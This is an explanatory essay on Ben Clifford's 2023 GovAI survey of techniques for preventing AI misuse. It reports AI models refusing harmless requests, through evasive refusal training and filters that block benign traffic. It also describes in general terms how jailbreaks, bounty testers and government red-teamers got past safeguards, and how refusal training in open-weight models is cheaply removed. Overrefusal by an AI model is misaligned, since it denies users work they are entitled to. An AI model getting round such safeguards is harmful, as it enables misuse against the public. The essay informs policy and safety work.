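# Ben Clifford's "Preventing AI Misuse: Current Techniques" (GovAI, 2023)

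## The post, its author and who has cited it

Ben Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* is a short survey for policymakers of the measures that AI developers take to stop people using their models to do harm. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published it on its research blog in December 2023, with a notice that posts there represent their authors' views and not the organisation's. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on how to regulate advanced AI, cites the post in two footnotes and dates it to 17 December in both. No other source seems to give the day, but it is consistent with Clifford's discussion of DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released that autumn.

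### Terms and claims

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. For example, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a well-meaning user has malfunctioned rather than been misused. Anderljung and Hazell admit that what counts as harmful is a political question, so they stick to cases that most people would call harmful. Clifford doesn't define misuse but has similar cases in mind. Realistic fake media is already possible, and cyberattacks, voter manipulation or biological attacks may follow.

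The models in question are general-purpose, a term that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. This breadth is a large part of why misuse is hard to prevent. A developer can't simply leave out the harmful function, because a model that can write a polite reminder to a customer can use the same skill to write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up money or passwords.

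Clifford covers six techniques: fine-tuning (training an existing model further), filters that block harmful requests or answers, rejection sampling (generating several answers and showing only the best-scoring one), system prompts (standing instructions that users usually don't see), dataset filtering (removing harmful material before training), and restricting users when monitoring suggests misuse.

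How much any of these can do depends on how people access the model. Many developers keep the model on their own computers and let others use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), so they can check requests and answers and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour, and then run or change the model on their own hardware. Clifford calls these models "open-source", a looser term, since developers who release the weights often don't release the training data.

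API access doesn't prevent all misuse, because users can still try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. For instance, a user might put the request in a different language or present it as a scene from a play.

Clifford argues that no existing technique for preventing misuse is wholly reliable, even when the model is behind an API, and that the techniques are currently ineffective for open-weight models because users can remove them. Clifford also argues that if future models gain sufficiently dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody plan and carry out a biological attack, it may not be responsible to release them until the techniques improve.

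That last claim is heavily hedged. Clifford thinks the benefits of 2023's models likely outweighed their harms, and he doesn't say that developers should have held any of them back. The claim also differs in kind from the other two. Anyone can test whether a safeguard holds by attacking it, but deciding whether an imperfect safeguard is good enough for release requires judging how much harm its failures could do, and successful jailbreaks alone can't settle that.

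### Preventing misuse and limiting its harm

Clifford surveys only measures that "prevent an act of misuse from taking place". The "Misuse Chain", a scheme from the paper Anderljung and Hazell had posted nine months earlier, helps show what this leaves out. Both worked at GovAI, and Clifford thanks them for feedback on the post.

The chain runs from gaining the capabilities to commit a misuse, through the harm it does, to how other people respond. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's August 2023 summary for GovAI's blog, uses the example of pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. At the capabilities stage, a company can block its image generator from producing sexual images, and can decline to release the system for download so that nobody removes the block. If someone makes such images anyway, social media platforms can limit the harm by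 identifying them and stopping them from spreading. Afterwards, the company can revoke the culprit's access, the courts can punish the culprit, and victims can seek a remedy.

Clifford's six techniques mostly belong to the capabilities stage, but they cover only a small part of it. Anderljung and Hazell also include in this stage controls on the hardware needed to build powerful models, and controls unrelated to AI. Limits on the sale of precursor chemicals are one example, since a design for a new toxin is of little use without the ingredients. They also list know-your-customer checks on users. Clifford discusses neither these checks nor the gradual release of a model to larger groups. Weaknesses in the six techniques therefore don't show that every barrier between a malicious user and a catastrophe is weak.

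The earlier in the chain a measure acts, the more legitimate use it tends to block along with the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, if a developer forbids a language model to write anything about violence, the model will produce less harmful text, but it also can't help with a crime novel. They therefore prefer to mitigate harm or respond to it where possible. They are more willing to restrict capabilities when the potential harm is especially large, when later measures do too little alone, or when a restriction can target the misuse without much effect on everyone else.

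Biological weapons easily meet the test of severity. They probably also meet the test of weak later measures, because nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a platform can remove a fake picture. This seems the best argument for looking at prevention separately, as Clifford does, even though the later stages may do more good with fewer drawbacks for many everyday misuses.

Clifford mentions watermarking only in a footnote and leaves it out of the six techniques, because he classes it as a way to mitigate the harm from misuse, useful against misinformation and spam. A watermark is a subtle alteration to an AI system's output that lets people verify later that a machine made it. For text, as Anderljung and Hazell describe it, the developer makes the model slightly more likely to use certain words or phrases. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector can pick it up in a long enough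 passage. A user who asks for a fake photograph of a politician still gets it, and the watermark only helps others recognise afterwards that it was machine-made.

The point extends further than Clifford takes it. A watermark helps when the harm depends on people mistaking where something came from, but it doesn't make instructions for building a weapon any less effective.

In the footnote, Clifford also wrote that he thought watermarks were most promising for images and music. Researchers, including some at OpenAI, had built prototypes for text, but these had limited effectiveness and were not widely used. Anderljung and Hazell note that a second AI system might remove a text watermark by paraphrasing. By July 2024, Schuett and colleagues could cite a Google DeepMind announcement about watermarking AI-generated text and video, so Clifford's remark about deployment was already becoming outdated.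 They still found that watermarks did not consistently survive tampering.

Preventing misuse and limiting its harm overlap. Anderljung and Hazell discuss watermarks under the capabilities stage, as a way of "amending" a misuse so that later responses work better. But watermarks can also deter misuse, because some people will not try it if the police can trace a text back to the person who ordered it. Monitoring-based restrictions are only partly preventative, since a developer who bans a user after a successful misuse has prevented only the next one. Clifford acknowledges this and separates monitoring from the "purely preventative" techniques.

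Still, sorting measures by their main effect seems reasonable, and others have done much the same. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) classes watermarking as a way to monitor systems after deployment, and its example of preventing misuse is training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Clifford's work on the international reports

Clifford came to AI policy from business. The biography on the website of GovAI mentions a startup that Clifford founded, sales teams, product management and a philosophy degree from the University of Warwick. At GovAI, Clifford worked with the UK government on the AI Safety Summit, which brought governments together at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and on the AI Safety Institute, the government's own body for work on advanced AI. The biography also lists "an explainer on current AI safety techniques", evidently this post.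 Explainer is the right word: Clifford ran no experiments for it and relies on what developers and outside researchers had reported. (Matt Clifford, whom TIME describes as vice-chair of the AI Safety Institute's advisory board, is a different person.)

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support an international review of the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to GovAI, Clifford was project manager for the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The UK government (2024) published it on 17 May, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The contributors' page doesn't name the members of the British secretariat, so GovAI is the only source for Clifford's role. The full report of January 2025, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists Clifford as one of eight secretariat members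 from the AI Safety Institute. The secretariat list of the 2026 edition doesn't include Clifford.

These reports are not a guide to Clifford's opinions, because a secretariat runs such a project but does not decide what the experts conclude. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the secretariat oversaw the administration, convened the panel of experts nominated by the countries, collated the panel's comments and advised the chair, including on how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. The chair made the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. Bengio says the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise says that the secretariat gave "operational support" and organised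 the review, and that neither industry nor government had influence over the content.

Someone who advises on how to present a report to policymakers may well influence its wording, but that is far from writing it. Where the international reports agree with the post, they are other experts' assessments, and are as strong as those experts' evidence.

### Who has cited it

Searches for the post's title and web address turn up only one work that cites it, *From Principles to Rules*, which Schuett and colleagues wrote for an Oxford University Press handbook. The post may also be on course reading lists, which such searches easily miss.

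Schuett and colleagues cite the post twice. In one footnote, it is cited with four other works to support the suggestion that regulators might require developers to monitor for misuse. In the other, it is one of four sources for a list of prevention practices: restricting access to models, training them further on human or AI feedback, filtering inputs and outputs, and using system prompts. This list clearly overlaps with Clifford's, but it omits rejection sampling and puts the removal of harmful training data under a separate heading. Schuett and colleagues don't discuss Clifford's argument in either footnote. They use the post as a reference for what the techniques are.

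Their own argument is relevant to the post. They ask whether lawmakers should impose specific rules on developers (for example, that they must fine-tune a model in a certain way) or broad principles (that a system must be safe and secure), and they consider nine safety practices in turn. They think requirements for preventing and monitoring misuse "should likely be quite abstract", because the best techniques will probably change. For example, developers had relied for years on human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, and then new research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. They would therefore have standard-setters name a goal, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking, and let developers decide how to meet it. They favour rather specific requirements for watermarks and other marks of AI origin,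 since these can build on existing industry standards.

This is consistent with Clifford's survey. If no technique is reliable, a law that names one could oblige developers to keep using a weak safeguard after a better one is available. But Schuett and colleagues concede that principles give developers less certainty and are more expensive to enforce. They also describe regulators' expertise as limited and want governments to build it up urgently, which matters because a robustness target is only as useful as the regulator's ability to measure robustness.

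The two citations are weak evidence of influence. Four of the five people who wrote the chapter list GovAI as an affiliation; the exception is Alexis Carlier of RAND, an American research organisation. Two of the four, Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, are among the nine people Clifford thanks for feedback on the post. Alan Chan and Patrick Levermore gave feedback on both the post and the chapter. The citations show that Clifford's colleagues knew the post and found it useful, but not whether it reached policymakers, its intended readers.

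## How the six techniques work

### Fine-tuning

Clifford starts with fine-tuning, which he describes as the main way companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce harmful outputs. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to refuse requests. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of chosen material then adjusts the model's weights to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

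The simplest material is example answers. Somebody writes a request for a bomb recipe and a polite refusal to go with it, and the model learns to imitate the refusal. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
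2. GPT-3 produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Clifford describes RLHF as humans scoring the model's responses, which is a slight simplification. Humans judge a sample of responses, and a reward model based on their judgments then scores responses during training, including kinds no human has seen.

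Ouyang and colleagues mainly wanted a model that follows instructions. Clifford cites GPT-4 as an example of the same approach used against misuse. OpenAI trained it to reject requests for prohibited content, such as instructions for cyberattacks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), without such measures the model could give more detailed guidance on illegal activities.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some of the human judgements with an AI's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used about ten written principles to do this. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests. When asked to help hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to say what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite it, and the new version warned that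 hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They fine-tuned a model on such rewritten answers. That model then gave two answers to each harmful prompt, an AI picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these choices in training the reward model. Humans still judged helpfulness. RLAIF is attractive largely because of its price. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI ranking as much cheaper than human feedback, with similar or better results on benchmarks in initial studies.

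According to Clifford, the drawback of fine-tuning is that models also refuse some harmless requests. Bai and colleagues had seen this in their earlier assistant, which often wouldn't answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced the problem to raters, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. A model trained on such ratings can easily learn to evade harmless requests too.

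Developers have since tried to make the training less all-or-nothing. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, which works badly when the same question could come from a fireworks technician or a bomber. For GPT-5, the company penalised unsafe answers according to their severity and rewarded safe ones for being helpful. When asked for the exact current and wiring to ignite a firework charge, OpenAI's older o3 model supplied the numbers. GPT-5 declined to, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier. OpenAI still used trained refusals as one layer of protection in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

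### Filters

A filter checks what goes into or comes out of the model, without changing the model itself. It is often a smaller AI model, called a classifier, that estimates the probability that a text belongs to a banned category, such as threats of violence. If the estimate is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the system blocks the request or withholds the answer.

A developer needs labelled examples to train a classifier, and harmful ones can be hard to find. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe building OpenAI's moderation filter in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, or about four and two prompts in every 10,000. So the researchers used each version of the filter to choose what people should label next. They took some texts at random,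 some that the filter rated as probably harmful, and some whose ratings were least certain. This turned up as many as 22 times more harmful examples.

An early version of the filter classed the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because the phrase had appeared in so many hateful sentences. To correct this, the researchers added made-up sentences that applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that neither the insult nor the group would trigger the filter by itself.

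Clifford mentions the shortcut of having a general language model judge the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in a 2025 report that this is easy to set up, since asking the model in one line whether the text is harmful can work well. But running a large model on every message is slow and expensive.

Developers have good reason to filter both requests and outputs. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of a user who wants a bloody picture and asks for "red liquid". A filter on requests may miss this because the wording looks harmless, but a filter on images can still catch the result.

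The main drawback of a filter is that it blocks some harmless content by mistake. Because misuse is rare, these mistakes can far outnumber the harmful requests it blocks. Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, though the share of harmful requests is not far below what Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats.) The filter blocks 95 harmful requests, but it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

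The developer can raise the threshold to interrupt fewer people, but then more harmful requests get through. Whether stopping 95 requests justifies 9,999 interruptions depends on what the 95 people wanted. The filter is probably worth having if a few of them wanted help with a pathogen, but probably not if they all wanted rude poems. Clifford similarly says that some safeguards on 2023 models may not have been worth the burden on users.

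Filters were standard in 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company checked the written request, any picture the user had uploaded and the finished image. Filters still blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic set them cautiously on its Fable 5.1 model because of the model's skill at hacking, and accepted that they would block some benign uses. Developers can reduce the disruption by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In early data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch.

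### Rejection sampling

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same request. In rejection sampling, the model produces several answers, and an automatic scorer rates them, for example for potential harm, and selects the one to show.

Suppose each answer to a request independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the scorer never makes a mistake. With four answers instead of one, the user gets harmful content only if all four are harmful, so the chance falls from 20% to 0.16% (0.2⁴).

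That is an impressive improvement for a method that requires no further training of the model, but it depends heavily on the answers being independent. If the model instead always complies with one request in five and never with the other four, the average rate of harmful answers is still 0.2, but generating four answers doesn't reduce it, because all four answers to the bad request are harmful. A successful jailbreak pushes the model towards this situation. The system could decline to show anything when every answer scores badly, but then the scorer is working as an output filter.

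Clifford's example of rejection sampling is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model produce 4, 16 or 64 answers and used a reward model to choose among them. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They were judging accuracy, coherence and usefulness, and Clifford says that OpenAI used the method to make the model more helpful and accurate. The result shows that rejection sampling can improve answers on whatever the scorer measures, but it isn't evidence that the method prevents misuse. A scorer that measured only usefulness might well pick the most useful answer to a malicious question.

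Generating 64 answers takes roughly 64 times as much computing power as generating one, which may help explain why the method seems to have become less prominent as a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 summary of common measures doesn't list it among its examples, although developers could be using it without saying so.

### System prompts

A system prompt is ordinary text that the developer places before the user's message. The model processes the two together to produce a response. Clifford gives the example "ignore harmful requests", which can reduce harmful outputs, according to research he cites.

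A system prompt only makes certain responses more likely. Training has taught the model to follow instructions, but nothing enforces the ones in the system prompt, and the user's message may contain conflicting ones. A blocklist, by contrast, is software that stops every request containing a listed word, no matter what else it contains.

OpenAI used both written rules and blocklists for DALL·E 3. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* describes a complex set of rules against discriminatory or potentially illegal images. OpenAI gave these rules to ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the image generator.

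Clifford names no particular drawback of system prompts, and their drawbacks are indeed small. The model has to process the extra text with every request, and badly worded rules can cause needless refusals, but the developer can rewrite them in an afternoon. OpenAI faced a trade-off between effectiveness and speed when it tested ways to make DALL·E 3 show a wider range of people, a goal unrelated to misuse. Rewording the system prompt raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a step in which GPT-4 rewrote each request raised it to 75.3, but OpenAI launched with only the reworded prompt, partly because the extra step would have made users wait longer.

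The fix is still useful because it is fast. When Anthropic found in 2026 that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai.

### Dataset filtering

Dataset filtering is meant to keep a model from learning harmful material, whereas fine-tuning and system prompts discourage it from using what it has learned. The developer runs a classifier, much like the ones that check requests, over the training data and removes whatever it flags.

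For DALL·E 2, the predecessor of Clifford's example, OpenAI described the sexual and violent images it wanted to remove, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category, and had people label the difficult cases as the classifier improved. It then set the classifier's threshold low, preferring to lose good images over keeping bad ones, because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. That difficulty is also why filtering must come before training. Clifford counts this as a separate downside, since a developer who finds a gap in the filter after training has to train the model again to fix it.

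Because the threshold was low, OpenAI discarded about 5% of its data, and most of what it discarded didn't break its rules. The filter also changed how the model depicted people. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, probably because images of women in the data were more often sexualised. An earlier model trained on filtered data produced almost nothing but men when asked for a picture of "a ceo". OpenAI largely corrected the skew by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made less common.

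Clifford says that OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from DALL·E 3's training data, but OpenAI claims only to have made "an effort to filter the most explicit content". It loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images compared with DALL·E 2, partly to reduce the bias against women. It relied on narrower filters for the worst categories, and on checks of requests and finished images for much of the rest.

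Filtering text poses a further problem because the same knowledge often has good and bad uses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that material on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines as well as weapons, and that a model may work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts. Its members filtered training data in 2025, but it advised against using filtering alone and said that developers relied more on safeguards added after training.

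### Monitoring-based restrictions

Monitoring means tracking what a user does over time. In Clifford's example, an input filter keeps blocking a user's requests, and the developer's system flags that user as high-risk. The developer may then warn them, temporarily reduce their access, or ban them.

Counting repeated blocks helps identify misuse because a single blocked request is weak evidence. Suppose the hypothetical filter described earlier, which wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, makes its mistakes independently. An ordinary user who sends ten harmless requests then has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having three or more blocked, while someone who sends ten harmful requests is almost certain to have that many blocked. Real mistakes aren't independent, though. A virologist or security researcher may set off the filter every day by doing their job, and will look like a persistent attacker.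 So it makes sense to start with a warning and keep bans for clearer cases.

By 2026, a developer could also respond by making the model itself more cautious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts assessed as higher-risk. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

Clifford's main worry about monitoring is privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. He proposes producing reports about high-level patterns of misuse, so that staff needn't read individuals' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that does roughly this.

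Clio uses AI models to read conversations. For each one, it records a few attributes, such as the language, the length and a short description of the topic. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse, from broad headings such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with writing a dark comedy.

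Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. The model also omits private details when it summarises a group. Finally, a model checks the summaries and deletes any group that still reveals private details. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. The groups also seem fairly accurate. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category.

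Clio has caught misuse that checking conversations one at a time would miss. It revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's filters, which had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful.

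But this only partly supports Clifford's answer. A developer has to identify a user to ban them, so when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts these results to a small number of authorised staff, who may read flagged conversations. Aggregate reports can show what kinds of misuse exist, but acting on them requires giving up some of the privacy that made them attractive. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, which is the case that matters most for biological weapons, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

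### Where each technique acts

What happens to a safeguard when somebody downloads an open-weight model depends on whether it has shaped the weights or operates somewhere around them.

Dataset filtering removes material from the training data, so the model never learns it. This effect remains when someone downloads the model, and they can't switch it off. To add the missing knowledge, they have to train the model further or paste the relevant text into a request.

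Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a downloaded copy still refuses some requests at first. But the Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as changing surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. The knowledge is still in the weights, and more fine-tuning can remove the refusals, which is usually easier than teaching the model something it never knew.

Filters, rejection sampling and system prompts are part of the software around the model. A developer can publish that software with the weights, but whoever downloads them decides whether to run it. Clifford notes that changing a few lines of code is often enough to disable it.

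Monitoring-based restrictions act on the user's account. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to suspend, and the developer never sees their requests. OpenAI trained Astra to behave more strictly with high-risk users. This ability is in the model's weights, but the user's account determines whether it is turned on, so a person with their own copy of such a model could leave it off.

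## How reliable the safeguards are, behind an API and after download

### GPT-4 and the 82% figure

Clifford relies mostly on evidence about GPT-4 for his claim that safeguards are unreliable even behind an API. He writes that OpenAI reduced rule-breaking responses by 82%, but doesn't give the baseline. The figure comes from OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that the company's rules forbid, such as instructions for making a bomb.

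An 82% reduction doesn't show how often GPT-4 still breaks the rules. The rate could have fallen from 100 in every 1,000 prompts with GPT-3.5 to 18 with GPT-4, or from 500 to 90. For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI gave both models' rates, 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4.

Even the absolute rate is a poor guide to how well the safeguard stops someone trying to get past it, because they can keep trying. If the safeguard fails on 18 of every 1,000 prompts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but someone who learns from each failed attempt may well do better. OpenAI admitted that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4 and recommended monitoring for abuse as well. According to Clifford, people jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety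 measures. His verdict that models were still "relatively trivial" to jailbreak seems fair for 2023.

Repeated attempts were still a problem two years later. Bengio's November 2025 update to the international report covers prompt-injection attacks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to developers' own figures, the success rate fell slightly over time, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a model could resist 93% of individual attempts and still have that failure rate.

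### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a later defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers of both kinds, which the researchers then translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier keeps reassessing the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

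The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning a single method that works on most questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell which of a model's answers are wrong, so one leaked answer is much less useful than a method that works every time. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation based on their most successful tester, but call it illustrative because real steps aren't independent or equally difficult.

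To test the defence, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

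The prototype's result was strong, but it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impossible to sell. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. These jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model that had only its refusal training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, an automated test doesn't adapt to the defence as a determined person would.

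People eventually broke the first generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers sent 695,000 queries to a version that Anthropic had tuned to refuse few harmless requests. They found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that get substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on every question and took an average of 27 hours to find.

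One flaw in the earlier system was that its second classifier checked the answer without the request, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. The new system checks both together. It starts with a linear probe, which takes very little computing power and estimates harm from numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The new system needs 3.5% of the extra computing power that the earlier one needed.

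Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is modest. They compare the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The reduction in cost is very large.

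Attackers may still be able to break the new system. Paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but more skilled attackers outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. However, a successful jailbreak can make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that had troubled the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the damage varied so much that attackers could probably find less damaging methods.

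### The British government's tests

Anthropic has an interest in its own classifiers looking good, so outside tests are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, attacks developers' systems with their cooperation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

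AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second system's took over seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

An attack that takes seven hours gives the developer more opportunity to notice a suspicious account. It is probably also beyond many people who could have copied a known method in ten minutes, though a patient expert could still carry it out.

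The improvement was also uneven. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found the same model much easier to jailbreak for other harmful purposes. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't much harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences.

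In 2025, "relatively trivial" still applied to some systems but no longer to the best-defended ones. The more cautious claim, that no safeguard is wholly reliable, fits all of AISI's results.

### Defence in depth

Much of the progress came from combining safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. Clifford covers the techniques one at a time and doesn't discuss how well they work together. This is a significant omission because several unreliable safeguards can make a fairly reliable system.

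Suppose a developer uses three layers of safeguards, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they share a weakness, the same requests may get past every layer. In the worst case, 10% still get through.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of the prompts from their bounty programme. Against a model with only refusal training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifier for requests reduced this to 2%, and adding the one for answers reduced it to 0.5%.

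Layered safeguards help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, which uses the model's internal computations, agreed less with an outside classifier than two outside classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and an outside classifier together also stopped more jailbreaks than the two outside classifiers did, although the probe takes far less compute to run.

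However, the 0.1% in the example is close to a best case, because the example treats attacks as random. An attacker can look for requests that fool all the layers, and according to Bengio's update, researchers have defeated multi-layered systems with attacks designed to break each layer. A bug in the surrounding software can also undermine a good classifier. During Anthropic's bounty programme, a bug let testers receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content.

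Extra layers also block more harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 3%. They would block fewer if they made the same mistakes, but filters work best against attackers when their mistakes differ.

### Why most safeguards fail after download

A developer who releases a model's weights loses the safeguards that operate around the model, such as filters and monitoring. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* calls both these measures and repairs "largely infeasible" once the weights are public. A developer who discovers a jailbreak in an API system can block it the next day, but can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

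A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but they are easy to remove. Clifford cites a study showing that people could undo the refusal fine-tuning in several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. The price is so low because the knowledge the model was trained to withhold is still in its weights.

Researchers have tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress the knowledge itself. But Bengio's update cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed its effects, and it describes protections for open-weight models overall as "immature". People already misuse these models on a significant scale. According to the update, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

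AISI found that open-weight models took about as little time to attack as the less well-defended API systems, so an API system isn't always safer in practice. Keeping the weights private makes stronger protection possible, but the developer still has to add it.

### The case of dataset filtering

Clifford says the techniques are ineffective for open-weight models, but he doesn't explain why that would include dataset filtering, whose effects should remain after the model is downloaded.

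O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. One model saw the full training data. For others, the researchers first removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained several terms from a technical list, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a classifier during the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

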